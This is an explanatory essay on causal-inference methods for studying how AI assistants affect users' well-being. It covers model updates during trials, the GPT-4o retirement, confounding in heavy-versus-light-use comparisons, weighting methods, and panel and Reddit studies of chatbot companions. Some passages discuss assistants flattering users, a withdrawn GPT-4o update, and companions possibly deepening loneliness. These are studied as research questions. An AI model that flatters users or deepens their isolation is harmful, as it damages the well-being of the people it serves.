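VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, worked out what researchers can still estimate when the assumption fails. The example in VanderWeele and Hernan's 2011 preprint of the same title is an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. They write the outcome as Y(a, k), where *a* is the treatment and *k* is the version, so that Y(surgery, 2) is how a patient would fare with the second surgeon. There are then two effects to choose between:

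effect of one version = E[Y(a, k)] − E[Y(a\*, k\*)]

overall effect = E[Y(a, K(a))] − E[Y(a\*, K(a\*))]

Here a\* is the alternative treatment, k\* is a version of it, and K(a) is the version a person would get if assigned treatment *a*. The overall effect averages over the surgeons that patients would have had.

Randomly assigning patients to surgery or no surgery is enough to estimate the overall effect of surgery, even if nobody recorded who operated. To estimate the effect of one surgeon, researchers must also know which surgeon each patient had, and different surgeons' patients must be comparable after adjustment for known differences. They often aren't, because a hospital may give its hardest cases to its best surgeon.

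A router creates the same problem. Suppose version A of the invented assistant sends conversations about distress to a more cautious model. At week 26, users sent to the cautious model will probably be less satisfied than A's other users, because they were distressed to begin with. A developer that compared these two groups might withdraw the model that was helping. The randomised comparison of A with B is still valid, but it estimates the effect of A as a whole, including its router.

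The relevant effect depends on who will use the estimate. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a patient who can't choose her surgeon needs the overall effect, and so does a health service, since the best surgeon cannot perform every operation. Similarly, a user who can't control which model the router picks needs the overall effect, while an engineer deciding which model to fix needs the effects of individual versions. Averages over versions also go out of date faster for assistants than for surgery, because a company can replace every model in its product overnight, while most of a hospital's surgeons will still be there next year.

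Differences between model versions are a problem for a study only if they affect the outcome it measures, and an update may affect some outcomes but not others. For example, an update that only makes replies faster might increase the hours people spend with the assistant without changing how lonely they are.

How a person comes to a treatment can also affect the outcome. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of breastfeeding, which mothers may continue for months or soon stop, and may combine with other feeding. If every mother were made to start, the mix of these patterns could differ from the mix among mothers who choose to start, and infant weights could differ as a result. Likewise, someone who picks a new model out of curiosity may use it differently from someone who relied on the model it replaced. A French experiment that let participants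 choose their tool has this complication too.

### A sequence of versions

Over a long trial, a user gets a series of versions. Sigerson and colleagues suggest writing her outcome as a function of the whole series, Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_t), where Z₁ is the version she had in the first period and Z_t the version in the last. The estimand is then a comparison of outcomes under two series.

In the invented trial, suppose each week on B lowers life satisfaction by 0.002 SD compared with a week on A, and these reductions add up without fading. If nothing changes, the groups differ by 26 × 0.002 = 0.052 SD at the end, and a trial with 10,000 people per group has about a 96% chance of detecting the difference. But in week 11 the company replaces A with an update, A′, which lowers life satisfaction by 0.003 SD a week compared with A.

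| Group | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–26 | Total cost compared with 26 weeks of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to A | A, no cost | A′, 16 × 0.003 | 0.048 SD |
| Assigned to B | B, 10 × 0.002 | B, 16 × 0.002 | 0.052 SD |

The groups now differ by only 0.004 SD. The chance of a statistically significant result falls to about 6%, barely above the usual 5% rate of false positives. The researchers will probably report no clear difference between A and B. A reader may conclude that B is harmless, although both groups are about 0.05 SD worse off than if they had stayed on A. The study can't detect this loss because no group stayed on A.

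The result also depends on how long the effects last. If only the most recent eight weeks affect how people feel in week 26, the A group is down by 8 × 0.003 = 0.024 SD and the B group by 8 × 0.002 = 0.016 SD. B then looks slightly better, even though it is worse than the version the trial was meant to compare it with.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study among the threats to internal validity, meaning the claim that the treatment caused the difference. The update in this trial doesn't undo the random assignment, and 0.004 SD is a correct estimate of the difference between 26 weeks of B and ten weeks of A followed by 16 of A′. It is wrong only if reported as the difference between A and B.

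To isolate the effect of A′, researchers need two series that differ in nothing else. They could randomise the A group again in week 11, leaving 5,000 people on A and moving 5,000 to A′. The two halves would differ by 0.048 SD at the end, but with so few people in each, the trial would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could also use the half that stayed on A to address the original question, with about an 85% chance of detecting the harm from B.

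Even this would only show what A′ does to people who have just had ten weeks of A. It might have a different effect on people who had been using B or had never used an assistant. Testing every possible history soon becomes impractical. With five updates that each user may or may not receive, there are 2⁵ = 32 series with only 625 people in each, which raises the smallest detectable difference between two series to 0.16 SD. If the researchers assume that the effects of updates add up, they can compare all the users who received an update with all those who did not, and the smallest detectable difference returns to 0.04 SD. That assumption rules out interactions, such as an update to memory that is harmless alone but harmful once a later update makes the model more flattering. Sigerson and colleagues list isolating single refinements and detecting interactions between them as open problems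 for the whole industry.

### The replacement of GPT‑4o

The best-known change of model version involved no random assignment. OpenAI released GPT‑4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT‑5 the default and removed GPT‑4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT‑4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

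The August switch to GPT‑5 was a natural experiment, an event that changes people's treatment for reasons unrelated to their own lives. OpenAI chose the date, so nobody moved to GPT‑5 that week because they were having a bad month. This removes a confounder that would bias a comparison between people who chose different models. But OpenAI switched most users at once, which left few people to compare them with. Users also got a new model, lost an old one and read a great deal about both in the same week, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

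GPT‑4o also changed as a treatment while it was still available. OpenAI updated it and withdrew the update in April 2025, and from September 2025 the router could switch a conversation to another model partway through. People who used GPT‑4o in January 2025 therefore had a different experience from those who used it in January 2026.

Much of the evidence on how users reacted to the change comes from their posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people had spent months learning its quirks and building routines around them. Posts with complaints about losing the choice of model were also more likely to include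 protests framed in terms of users' rights, but Lai treats this as an association, not proof of a cause.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them by theme, reason and demand. People complained about access to GPT‑4o, but also about changes in its behaviour while it was still available, and many doubted that its successors were adequate replacements.

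The posts show that some users felt a real loss and what they thought they had lost, but not how common the feeling was. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and people who were indifferent or pleased had little reason to use the hashtag. Some posters may also have exaggerated for an audience. Neither collection measures the same people's well-being before and after the switch, so we can't tell whether a user who was upset in August had recovered by October.

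Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the models' replies instead. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, such as a person describing panic attacks or a teenager looking for a friend. They ran each conversation, with its ten fixed user messages, five times on each of three OpenAI models (GPT‑4o, o4‑mini and GPT‑5‑mini). EmpathyC, an automated platform that uses a language model as the judge, scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

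| Average score | GPT‑4o | o4‑mini | GPT‑5‑mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT‑4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT‑5‑mini never fell below 7.8.

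Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in the models' approach to safety for a loss of empathy. Their data support a narrower claim, that one automated judge's scores showed no difference in empathy between these models in these conversations. Every model had a median score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. They didn't test GPT‑5, the model that replaced GPT‑4o as the default. They also used the API, which lets programmers send text to a model directly, with a short system prompt and none of the memory that ChatGPT may have built up about a user. A person who missed GPT‑4o may have been missing responses informed by that memory.

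The two kinds of evidence also concern different estimands. In sequence notation, a long-time user's outcome in autumn 2025 was something like Y(4o, 4o, 5), while a newcomer had used only GPT‑5. Only the long-time user's outcome includes grief over GPT‑4o. GPT‑5 could be better for newcomers but make long-time users worse off for a while, and scoring the models' replies would not reveal this.

### How users change when the model changes

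A new version can also change how people use the assistant. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied this in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations held on a public website between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who had agreed to share them. They separated the wording of each opening request, such as "Can you help me with", from its subject.

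Most people settled into a few habits within a handful of conversations. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five opening messages used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

The website offered only GPT‑3.5 at first and added GPT‑4 in October 2023. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three conversations with each model. They measured how much each person's wording varied, using a distance that is near zero when two phrasings are almost alike. The distance was close to zero among a person's last few conversations with GPT‑3.5. It was typically 0.1 to 0.2 between those conversations and the person's first few with GPT‑4, which is about as much variety as new users show when first trying things out.

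If a new model does make people experiment again, a trial that begins just after an update will partly measure the effects of that experimenting. In the invented trial, some of the weekly loss in life satisfaction under A′ might come from users relearning how to get what they want, and might vanish by week 20. Researchers could check by measuring life satisfaction every four weeks instead of only at the end.

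The WildChat result is only suggestive, though, and Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim. These users chose to try GPT‑4, perhaps because they had a new kind of task for it. Conversations on either side of a switch are also further apart in time than conversations in the same short run, so we would expect some extra variety anyway. People who stayed with GPT‑3.5 during the same weeks would have made a useful comparison. Zhu and colleagues identified users by internet address, so one "user" may be a household or an office.

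### Four ways to separate versions

Researchers and companies have four main ways to separate the effects of different model versions. Each suits a different question and depends on a different assumption.

| Design | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions: each group keeps one frozen version throughout | The effect of B compared with A, both unchanged | The frozen versions really stay the same, and users don't turn to newer models elsewhere |
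| Lasting random assignment: users stay in their groups while the company updates the products | The effect of one series of versions compared with another | Users stay in their groups, and the company records every update in each |
| Staggered release: randomly chosen users get the new version first and the rest get it later | The effect of having the new version during the gap | Chance alone decides who goes first, and people who are waiting don't react to the release or to what early users tell them |
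| Before-and-after comparison at a release date | The change in outcomes around the release | Without the release, outcomes would have continued along their earlier path |

Pinning gives the clearest answer to the original question, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it. But an outside researcher can pin only the versions a company offers. During 2025, OpenAI gave programmers access to ChatGPT's version of GPT‑4o under the label "chatgpt‑4o‑latest", which switched to the new version with each update. Wu reports that the company withdrew it in February 2026, and that the most recent fixed copy of GPT‑4o dates from November 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run a trial on the GPT‑4o that people protested about losing. A company can keep an old version running for its own trial, but it should not do so if the version proves dangerous.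 For example, it would have been hard to defend keeping people on the April 2025 update for 26 weeks to study its effects on them.

Researchers also have to trust that a pinned version stays the same. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated version of GPT‑4o to judge the answers of another model, which gradually used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the strategies the model ended up using on visual tasks, with zero meaning no change. The average over eight runs was 1.18 in May 2026, but in June, with the same procedure and version name, all eight runs gave zero.

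Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model, but nobody confirmed this. The requests went through another company's service, which could have malfunctioned or passed them to a different model. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June by another route, the strong effect returned. OpenAI could have silently updated the model and then reversed the change, but a fault in the first route would explain the same results, and exact zeros in every run look more like a fault than an update. In either case, the version name alone would not have revealed the problem. A long trial can guard against this by sending the same test questions to each version every week and checking whether the replies have changed.

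Lasting random assignment suits companies better because they can keep improving the product. Some already keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on an old version for months. The result is easier to interpret if the groups differ by a feature that survives updates. For example, the developer could define A as whatever model is current and B as the same model with instructions to be warmer. When both groups get new weights in week 11, the difference in warmth remains. The developer then has to check that the instructions make each new model warmer by about the same amount.

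Staggered release requires little extra work, since companies often release updates to a few users first anyway. It is weak for measuring slow effects, because the difference between the groups stops growing once everyone has the update. A release staggered over ten days can show whether an update crashes, but it gives almost no information about life satisfaction. Even if half of 20,000 users receive A′ eight weeks before the rest, an effect that grows by 0.003 SD a week will produce a difference of only 8 × 0.003 = 0.024 SD. The delay would have to be about 14 weeks for the difference to reach the 0.04 SD that a trial of this size can reliably detect.

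Outsiders can often make only a before-and-after comparison, which requires the strongest assumption, that nothing else affected the outcome. Suppose life satisfaction among ChatGPT users fell by 0.05 SD between July and December 2025. Shorter days and money worries before the holidays could have caused some of that drop. Researchers can subtract the change among users of another assistant whose model stayed the same. If satisfaction in that group fell by 0.03 SD, the remaining 0.02 SD might be due to the new ChatGPT model. This assumes that satisfaction in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the release did not lead people to switch assistants. Some probably did switch, since a user in one of the posts Lai collected describes getting used to Gemini instead.

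### Are results about retired models useless?

By Wu's count, GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and no model since the original has been the default for longer. Even that is too little time for most 26-week trials to recruit people, run, analyse the data and get through peer review. Most long-run results will therefore concern a model that the public can no longer use, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone should fund them.

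The objection is right about some results. Knowing only that B was 0.05 SD worse than A is of little use once the company has retired both. The two versions may have differed in flattery, factual accuracy, length of reply and much else, and a later model will combine these differently. In Keeman and Keeman's scores, crisis detection improved while advice safety got worse, so a trial comparing GPT‑4o with GPT‑5‑mini might find no overall effect because a benefit and a harm had cancelled out. That result would not carry over to a model that improved on both.

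Results about a behaviour can remain useful for longer than results about a model version. Suppose researchers use instructions to vary only how often a model flatters people, and find that raising the share of flattering replies from 20% to 40% lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 SD over 26 weeks. The company later replaces the model with one that flatters people in 30% of replies. If harm rises in proportion to flattery, the new model should lower life satisfaction by 0.025 SD compared with a model at 20%. Counting flattering replies takes days, so the company would have a warning early in the new model's use.

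For that prediction to hold, the flattery must have caused the harm. Instructions to flatter could also have made the model less accurate, and if those errors caused the harm, a later model that flatters people but gets its facts right might not repeat it. "Flattery" must also mean the same thing in both models. Praising someone's prose is different from praising their plan to resign without savings, but a simple count of flattering replies would include both equally. The later model must not have another feature that changes the effect, such as asking what could go wrong before it praises a plan. People must also react to flattery as they did before. Users who have learned that assistants flatter everyone may stop believing them, while a model that remembers two years of a user's life may be more convincing.

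Researchers can partly test whether an effect carries over to other models by running the same comparison on several models with different weights. If more flattery lowers life satisfaction by a similar amount in all of them, it is more reasonable to expect the same of the next model. If the effect appears in only one model, it probably depends on something else about that model. The UK advice trial varied three kinds of instruction independently, but only within GPT‑4o.

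A finding about a retired model still applies to the people who used it. If six months of using version B left some of them lonelier or in debt, withdrawing B does not undo the harm, and they may need help that the company would not know to offer without the finding.

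## Confounding: why heavy and light users differ anyway

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't assign people to a version of an assistant, or to any assistant at all, but they can compare heavy users with light users. This comparison can be badly misleading even when using an assistant has no effect on anyone.

In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely, and using an assistant has no effect on anyone. Among the lonely, 60% become heavy users, compared with 10% of everyone else. A year later, the lonely people rate their lives at 5 on a ten-point scale and the rest at 7, however much they used the assistant.

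| | Lonely | Not lonely | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 80 | 5.8 |
| Light users | 80 | 720 | 6.8 |

The heavy users are one point less satisfied, but the assistant caused none of that difference. With an SD of 2 points, the gap is 0.5 SD, ten times the harm in the invented trial. Surveying a million people would narrow the margin of error, but the gap would still be one point.

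Lonely people score 5 whether they are heavy or light users, and the others all score 7, so the gap disappears if researchers compare people who were equally lonely at the start. This method, called adjustment, works in this population because loneliness is the only confounder and the researchers measured it perfectly before anyone used the assistant.

### Need, reverse causation and feedback

Confounding by need is a long-standing problem in medicine, where epidemiologists call it confounding by indication. Slides on HIV treatment from ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, give an example in which the raw death rate for patients on zidovudine, an early HIV drug, was 3.6 times the rate for other patients. The comparison is confounded because doctors decided when to start treatment largely from a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, and patients with low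 counts were more likely to die anyway.

Many people start using a chatbot because something is wrong. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions, but having few contacts could itself explain some of that. In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, heavier users were lonelier, but participants chose how much to use the assistant, so existing differences between them could also explain some of the result.

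In the invented population, loneliness is a common cause of heavy use and lower later well-being. Reverse causation differs in that the outcome itself drives use. If a survey measures use and well-being on the same day, unhappy people turning to chatbots would produce the same correlation as chatbots making people unhappy.

Measuring use before well-being rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but not a common cause. A man whose marriage is failing may start talking to an AI companion in March and separate from his wife in June. The failing marriage would have caused both his use and his later misery. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be responding to it, or both, and that the order of events alone does not establish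 the cause.

If loneliness affects use and use also affects loneliness, then loneliness is a time-varying confounder that earlier use has changed. Someone who is lonely in January uses the assistant heavily in February. That changes how lonely she is in March, which affects how much she uses it in April. Researchers need to adjust for her loneliness in March because it is a confounder for her use in April. But it is also a result of her use in February, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

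### Why ordinary adjustment fails

In another invented example, a lottery gives 500 of 1,000 new users a free subscription. The winners use the assistant heavily for six months, and the other 500 use it lightly. Heavy use makes some people lonely, so after six months 40% of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 20% of the light users. From then on, people choose how much to use the assistant, and as before, 60% of the lonely and 10% of the rest are heavy users. At the end of the year, people who were lonely at the midpoint score 5 and the rest score 7. Use in the second half of the year has no effect on these scores.

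If everyone had been a heavy user all year, 40% would have become lonely and the average would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2. If everyone had been a light user all year, 20% would have become lonely and the average would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6. The true effect of a year of heavy use is therefore 6.2 − 6.6 = −0.4.

| Method | Heavy all year | Light all year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 6.2 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
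| Compare the groups as they are | 5.4 | 6.8 | −1.4 |
| Adjust for loneliness at the midpoint | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

The unadjusted comparison exaggerates the harm because lonely people were more likely to remain heavy users. Adjusting for loneliness hides the harm completely, because heavy use harms people by making them lonely, and the adjusted comparison is only between people who are equally lonely.

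*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes collider bias, a second reason why adjustment fails. Suppose some people in the example had lost a close relative, which made them lonely and lowered their life satisfaction, but nobody recorded the loss. Heavy use explains some of the loneliness among heavy users, so lonely light users are more likely than lonely heavy users to be bereaved. Comparing the two groups therefore makes heavy use look good for people.

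Adjustment can also hide a benefit. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, invented a cohort of 15,000 people in which 48% would have a bad outcome if treated in both of two periods, and 66% if treated in neither. The raw figures are 51% and 39%, so the treatment looks harmful. Ordinary adjustment for the confounder between the periods gives 59% for both, so the treatment appears to have no effect. Regression, stratification and matching are all biased in this situation, according to Evidence for Action (2021), a research programme that publishes notes on methods.

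### Weighting people instead

James Robins, an epidemiologist, developed methods for this problem from the 1980s onwards. One of them, inverse-probability weighting, counts some people more than others so that heavy and light users start out equally lonely on average. The final comparison then leaves loneliness out.

For each period, researchers estimate the probability that a person would use the assistant as much as she did, given her earlier use and her loneliness up to that point. Her weight is 1 divided by that probability. Over several periods, they multiply the weights together:

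weight = 1/P(use in period 1 | earlier loneliness) × 1/P(use in period 2 | use in period 1, loneliness up to period 2) × …

In the example, the lottery gave everyone the same probability of heavy use in the first half, so only the second-half part of the weight matters.

| Group | People | Probability of their use in the second half | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy all year, lonely at midpoint | 120 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 200 |
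| Heavy all year, not lonely | 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 300 |
| Light all year, lonely at midpoint | 40 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Light all year, not lonely | 360 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 400 |

After weighting, 40% of heavy users are lonely (200 of every 500), which is the share that heavy use actually produces, compared with 20% of light users. The weighted averages are 6.2 for heavy users and 6.6 for light users, which gives the correct effect of −0.4. The weights remove the influence of loneliness on later use but keep the influence of earlier use on loneliness.

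The last step is to fit a marginal structural model, an equation for what the average outcome would be under each possible history of use. For two periods, it could be

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for heavy use and 0 for light use in each half of the year. Fitted to the weighted data, β₁ is −0.4 and β₂ is 0, so all the harm comes from the first half.

Shinozaki and Suzuki warn readers not to confuse this equation with the weights, because each can be wrong in its own way. If researchers assume that only the total number of heavy periods matters, their equation gives −0.2 for each half of the year, even with correct weights. The total is right, but a user who cut back in July because of that estimate would gain nothing.

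*Long-term Exposure to Neighborhood Deprivation and Intimate Partner Violence Among Women*, a British study that used these methods, lists four assumptions behind them. All of them are demanding for AI assistants:

- Researchers have measured every confounder. Weighting corrects for loneliness only if somebody asked about loneliness, at the right times.
- The exposure has a clear definition. "Heavy use" could mean four hours a day of coding or four hours of talking about a divorce, and the model version may change in between.
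- Every kind of person has some chance of each level of use. In the example, 30 people who weren't lonely stand in for 300. If there had been none, no weight could have replaced them, and even with 30, a few unusual people can swing the result.
- The equations for the weights and the outcome are correct.

Researchers often reduce extreme weights by multiplying each one by the probability of the person's use given her earlier use alone. In the example, this cuts the largest weight from 10 to 3 without changing the averages.

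*On the Reciprocal Association Between Loneliness and Subjective Well-being* (VanderWeele, Hawkley and Cacioppo, 2012) applied marginal structural models to data on older adults in Cook County, Illinois, to estimate how loneliness and well-being affect each other. Loneliness one year before the final measurement seemed to affect well-being, but loneliness two years before did not. A similar analysis of assistant use would need repeated measurements of both use and loneliness.

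### A year-long panel in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026) collected such measurements in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveying adults four times over 12 months. The sample was 2,149 people, of whom half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Only 979 completed all four surveys. Each survey asked how often in the past four months people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so each time.

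Researchers often analyse such data with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both. Its simplest form is a pair of equations:

isolation next time = a + b × isolation now + c × use now

use next time = d + e × use now + f × isolation now

The coefficient *c* describes whether heavier users become more isolated than lighter users who started out equally isolated, and *f* describes whether isolated people go on to use chatbots more. Including the earlier value of each variable separates these two directions, which a single survey would mix together.

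When Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* says that increased use "led to" greater isolation, which the study's design can't establish.

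Dunn, in the same article, explains the disagreement between the two measures by saying that a general sense of connection is more stable than a feeling of isolation, so we would expect chatbots to affect it less. Measurement error could also explain it. Suppose that in the first invented population, where use has no effect, a survey question identifies 80% of the lonely people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Heavy users then average 5.1 and light users 5.7 among people the question flags, and 6.5 and 7.0 among everyone else. Adjusting for the answers removes only about half of the one-point gap, because heavy users are still more likely to be lonely than light users who gave the same answer. A single question is usually a noisier measure than a full scale, so adjusting for it is more likely to leave a false effect.

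The confounder that worries me least here would be personality, since some versions of the cross-lagged model compare each person with her own average.

A new episode of depression is a much more serious candidate for a confounder. It can build over months, leading someone to a chatbot in the spring and cutting her off from her friends by the summer. If depression explains both changes, the apparent effect of chatbot use disappears. The surveys asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, but depression often begins without one.

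Marginal structural models could handle the feedback in this panel. *The impact of school absence on mental health* took a similar approach in an English birth cohort, multiplying the weights from successive surveys to account for earlier absences and mental health problems. But weighting would not remove confounding by unmeasured depression.

### Two years of public posts

Surveys depend on what people are willing to report. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead. They found people who had written phrases such as "my Replika", referring to the companion chatbot, and took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date. They then collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after that date. They did the same for three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini;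 people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who posted about films or cute animals and had not discussed AI assistants.

These groups differed from the start, so the researchers used propensity-score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person belongs to the Replika group, based here on how often they posted beforehand, which words they used, and how often their posts showed signs of loneliness, grief, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared Replika users with the others in each band. After they dropped bands with too few people, 1,984 Replika users remained. The largest remaining difference on any of these characteristics was 0.23 SD, just under the usual limit of 0.25.

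The researchers also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts a comparison group's change from the users' change. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, this removes every constant difference between them, including unmeasured ones.

Automated classifiers estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The table shows how much higher these shares were among Replika users, and every difference is statistically significant.

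| Comparison group | Loneliness, matched | Loneliness, difference-in-differences | Suicidal thoughts, matched | Suicidal thoughts, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini users | 91% | 0.58% | 52% | 1.39% |
| Voice-assistant users | 106% | 0.58% | 28% | 0.95% |
| No AI assistant | 63% | 0.44% | 38% | 0.61% |

The large percentages are relative differences. If the difference-in-differences figures are percentage points, as the outcome suggests, 0.58 amounts to about one extra post expressing loneliness in every 170. The classifiers mislabelled about 10% of test posts, which is a high error rate for detecting so small a change. The two methods also gave different results for some outcomes. For example, Replika users showed 20% less anxiety than voice-assistant users in the matched comparison, but difference-in-differences showed no significant change.

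Losses shortly before users' first Replika posts could produce this result even if Replika had no effect. One of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and then set up a chatbot persona that resembled her. Suppose a woman's partner dies a month before she first posts about Replika, and from then on 20% of her posts express loneliness instead of 2%. Her average is only 3.5% for the year before that post, because 11 of the 12 months were normal, and 20% for the year after. Matching on the earlier average therefore does little to account for the loss, and difference-in-differences gives a rise of 16.5 percentage points, even if Replika had no effect on her. If 3.5% of Replika users had a loss like this and nobody in the comparison group did, that alone would produce the difference of 0.58 percentage points.

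Yuan and colleagues checked by eye that the groups had followed similar paths before the starting date. But in this example, the losses would raise the group's average by only about 0.6 points in the final month, which a smoothed curve could easily hide. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out life events around the same time.

### Testing for hidden confounding

Researchers can't adjust for a confounder they didn't measure, but they can look for signs of one with a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. If a difference appears anyway, something other than the treatment is causing it. For example, researchers could compare how satisfied heavy and light users were before the assistant existed. If the future heavy users were already less satisfied, the assistant didn't cause that gap.

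The hobby group in the UK advice trial was close to a negative control. Following advice was associated with improvement in that group too, which suggests that people who acted on advice were more likely to improve anyway.

A negative control works only if the suspected confounder affects it too. The voice-assistant group in the Replika study could serve as one, since few people would expect buying an Alexa to make someone lonely. But it is a poor test for bereavement, since few people buy an Alexa because their partner has died. The group with no AI assistant has the same weakness. The researchers gave its members placebo starting dates, spread over the calendar in the same way as the real ones. This helps to account for events that affected everyone, but nothing in particular had happened to these people on those dates. People who had just joined a forum for dating advice or new pet owners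 would make a better comparison, since many of them might also have joined after a loss. If their posts became lonelier by the same amount, the AI companion would no longer be the obvious explanation for the change in its users.

Sensitivity analysis takes a different approach and calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. For a confounder that a person either has or lacks, the false difference it creates is

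bias = (share of heavy users who have it − share of light users who have it) × its effect on the outcome

In the first invented population, this is (0.6 − 0.1) × (−2) = −1, which is the entire gap. Suppose a study finds a gap of 0.1 points, the size of the harm in the invented trial. A hidden problem that lowers life satisfaction by 2 points would explain that gap if it were only five percentage points more common among heavy users. Illness, debt or divorce could easily be such a problem. It is therefore very hard to establish an effect as small as 0.05 SD with an observational study, however many people it includes.

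For results expressed as ratios, researchers often report an E-value. If the observed ratio is R, then

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

An E-value is the minimum ratio by which a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. Treating the smallest of the Replika study's loneliness figures, 63%, as a ratio of 1.63 gives an E-value of about 2.6. A recent loss could therefore explain the result if it were about 2.6 times as common among new Replika users as among similar people, and made lonely posts about 2.6 times as frequent. Both seem plausible. An E-value cannot show whether such a confounder exists, so researchers have to judge that from what they know about the users.

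### The case for observational studies

Defenders of observational research can point to what trials leave out. The panel lasted a year and the Reddit data covered two, but some studies run much longer. Although no trial could assign people to ten years without loneliness, *Estimating the Effects of Hypothetical Loneliness Interventions on Memory Function* (2026) used 12 years of data on 10,136 American adults to compare ending loneliness once with keeping people free of it for ten years.

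Observational studies also capture how people use AI in everyday life. A Replika user, for example, picks her companion's name and personality and can talk to it at any hour. Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to such a personal technology would be neither practical nor ethical. That is too strong in general, since researchers have randomly assigned volunteers to chatbots, but it is hard to dispute for someone who is suicidal.

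People at the greatest risk are the least likely to be in a trial. The UK advice trial did not seek out people in crisis. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a caution from Dunn, who helped run a trial of chatbots with first-year students, that students have many opportunities to socialise, so the results may differ for more isolated people. If a companion harms only a small group of very lonely adults, a trial of students could miss the harm.

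These are good reasons to run observational studies, but they don't make the estimates less biased. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi et al., 2011) found larger average effects in studies without random assignment than in randomised ones. The bias could run in the opposite direction for AI companions, because people who turn to them when things are getting worse will make the companions look more harmful than they are.

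Observational studies can reach vulnerable people, but confounding by need is likely to be worst for them. Better data would reduce the problem. Monthly surveys could show whether a loss or an episode of depression began before or after the person started using a companion. Researchers could also compare companion users with equally lonely people who sought help elsewhere, such as from a support group or a telephone helpline, so that both groups had looked for help at a bad time.

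## What randomised trials of several weeks have found

Random assignment removes confounding by need. Since 2024, several teams have run randomised trials of AI assistants, most lasting between two and six weeks. In some, every participant used an assistant, and researchers randomised only its features or behaviour. Those trials can compare assistants with each other, but they can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

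### Features of the assistant

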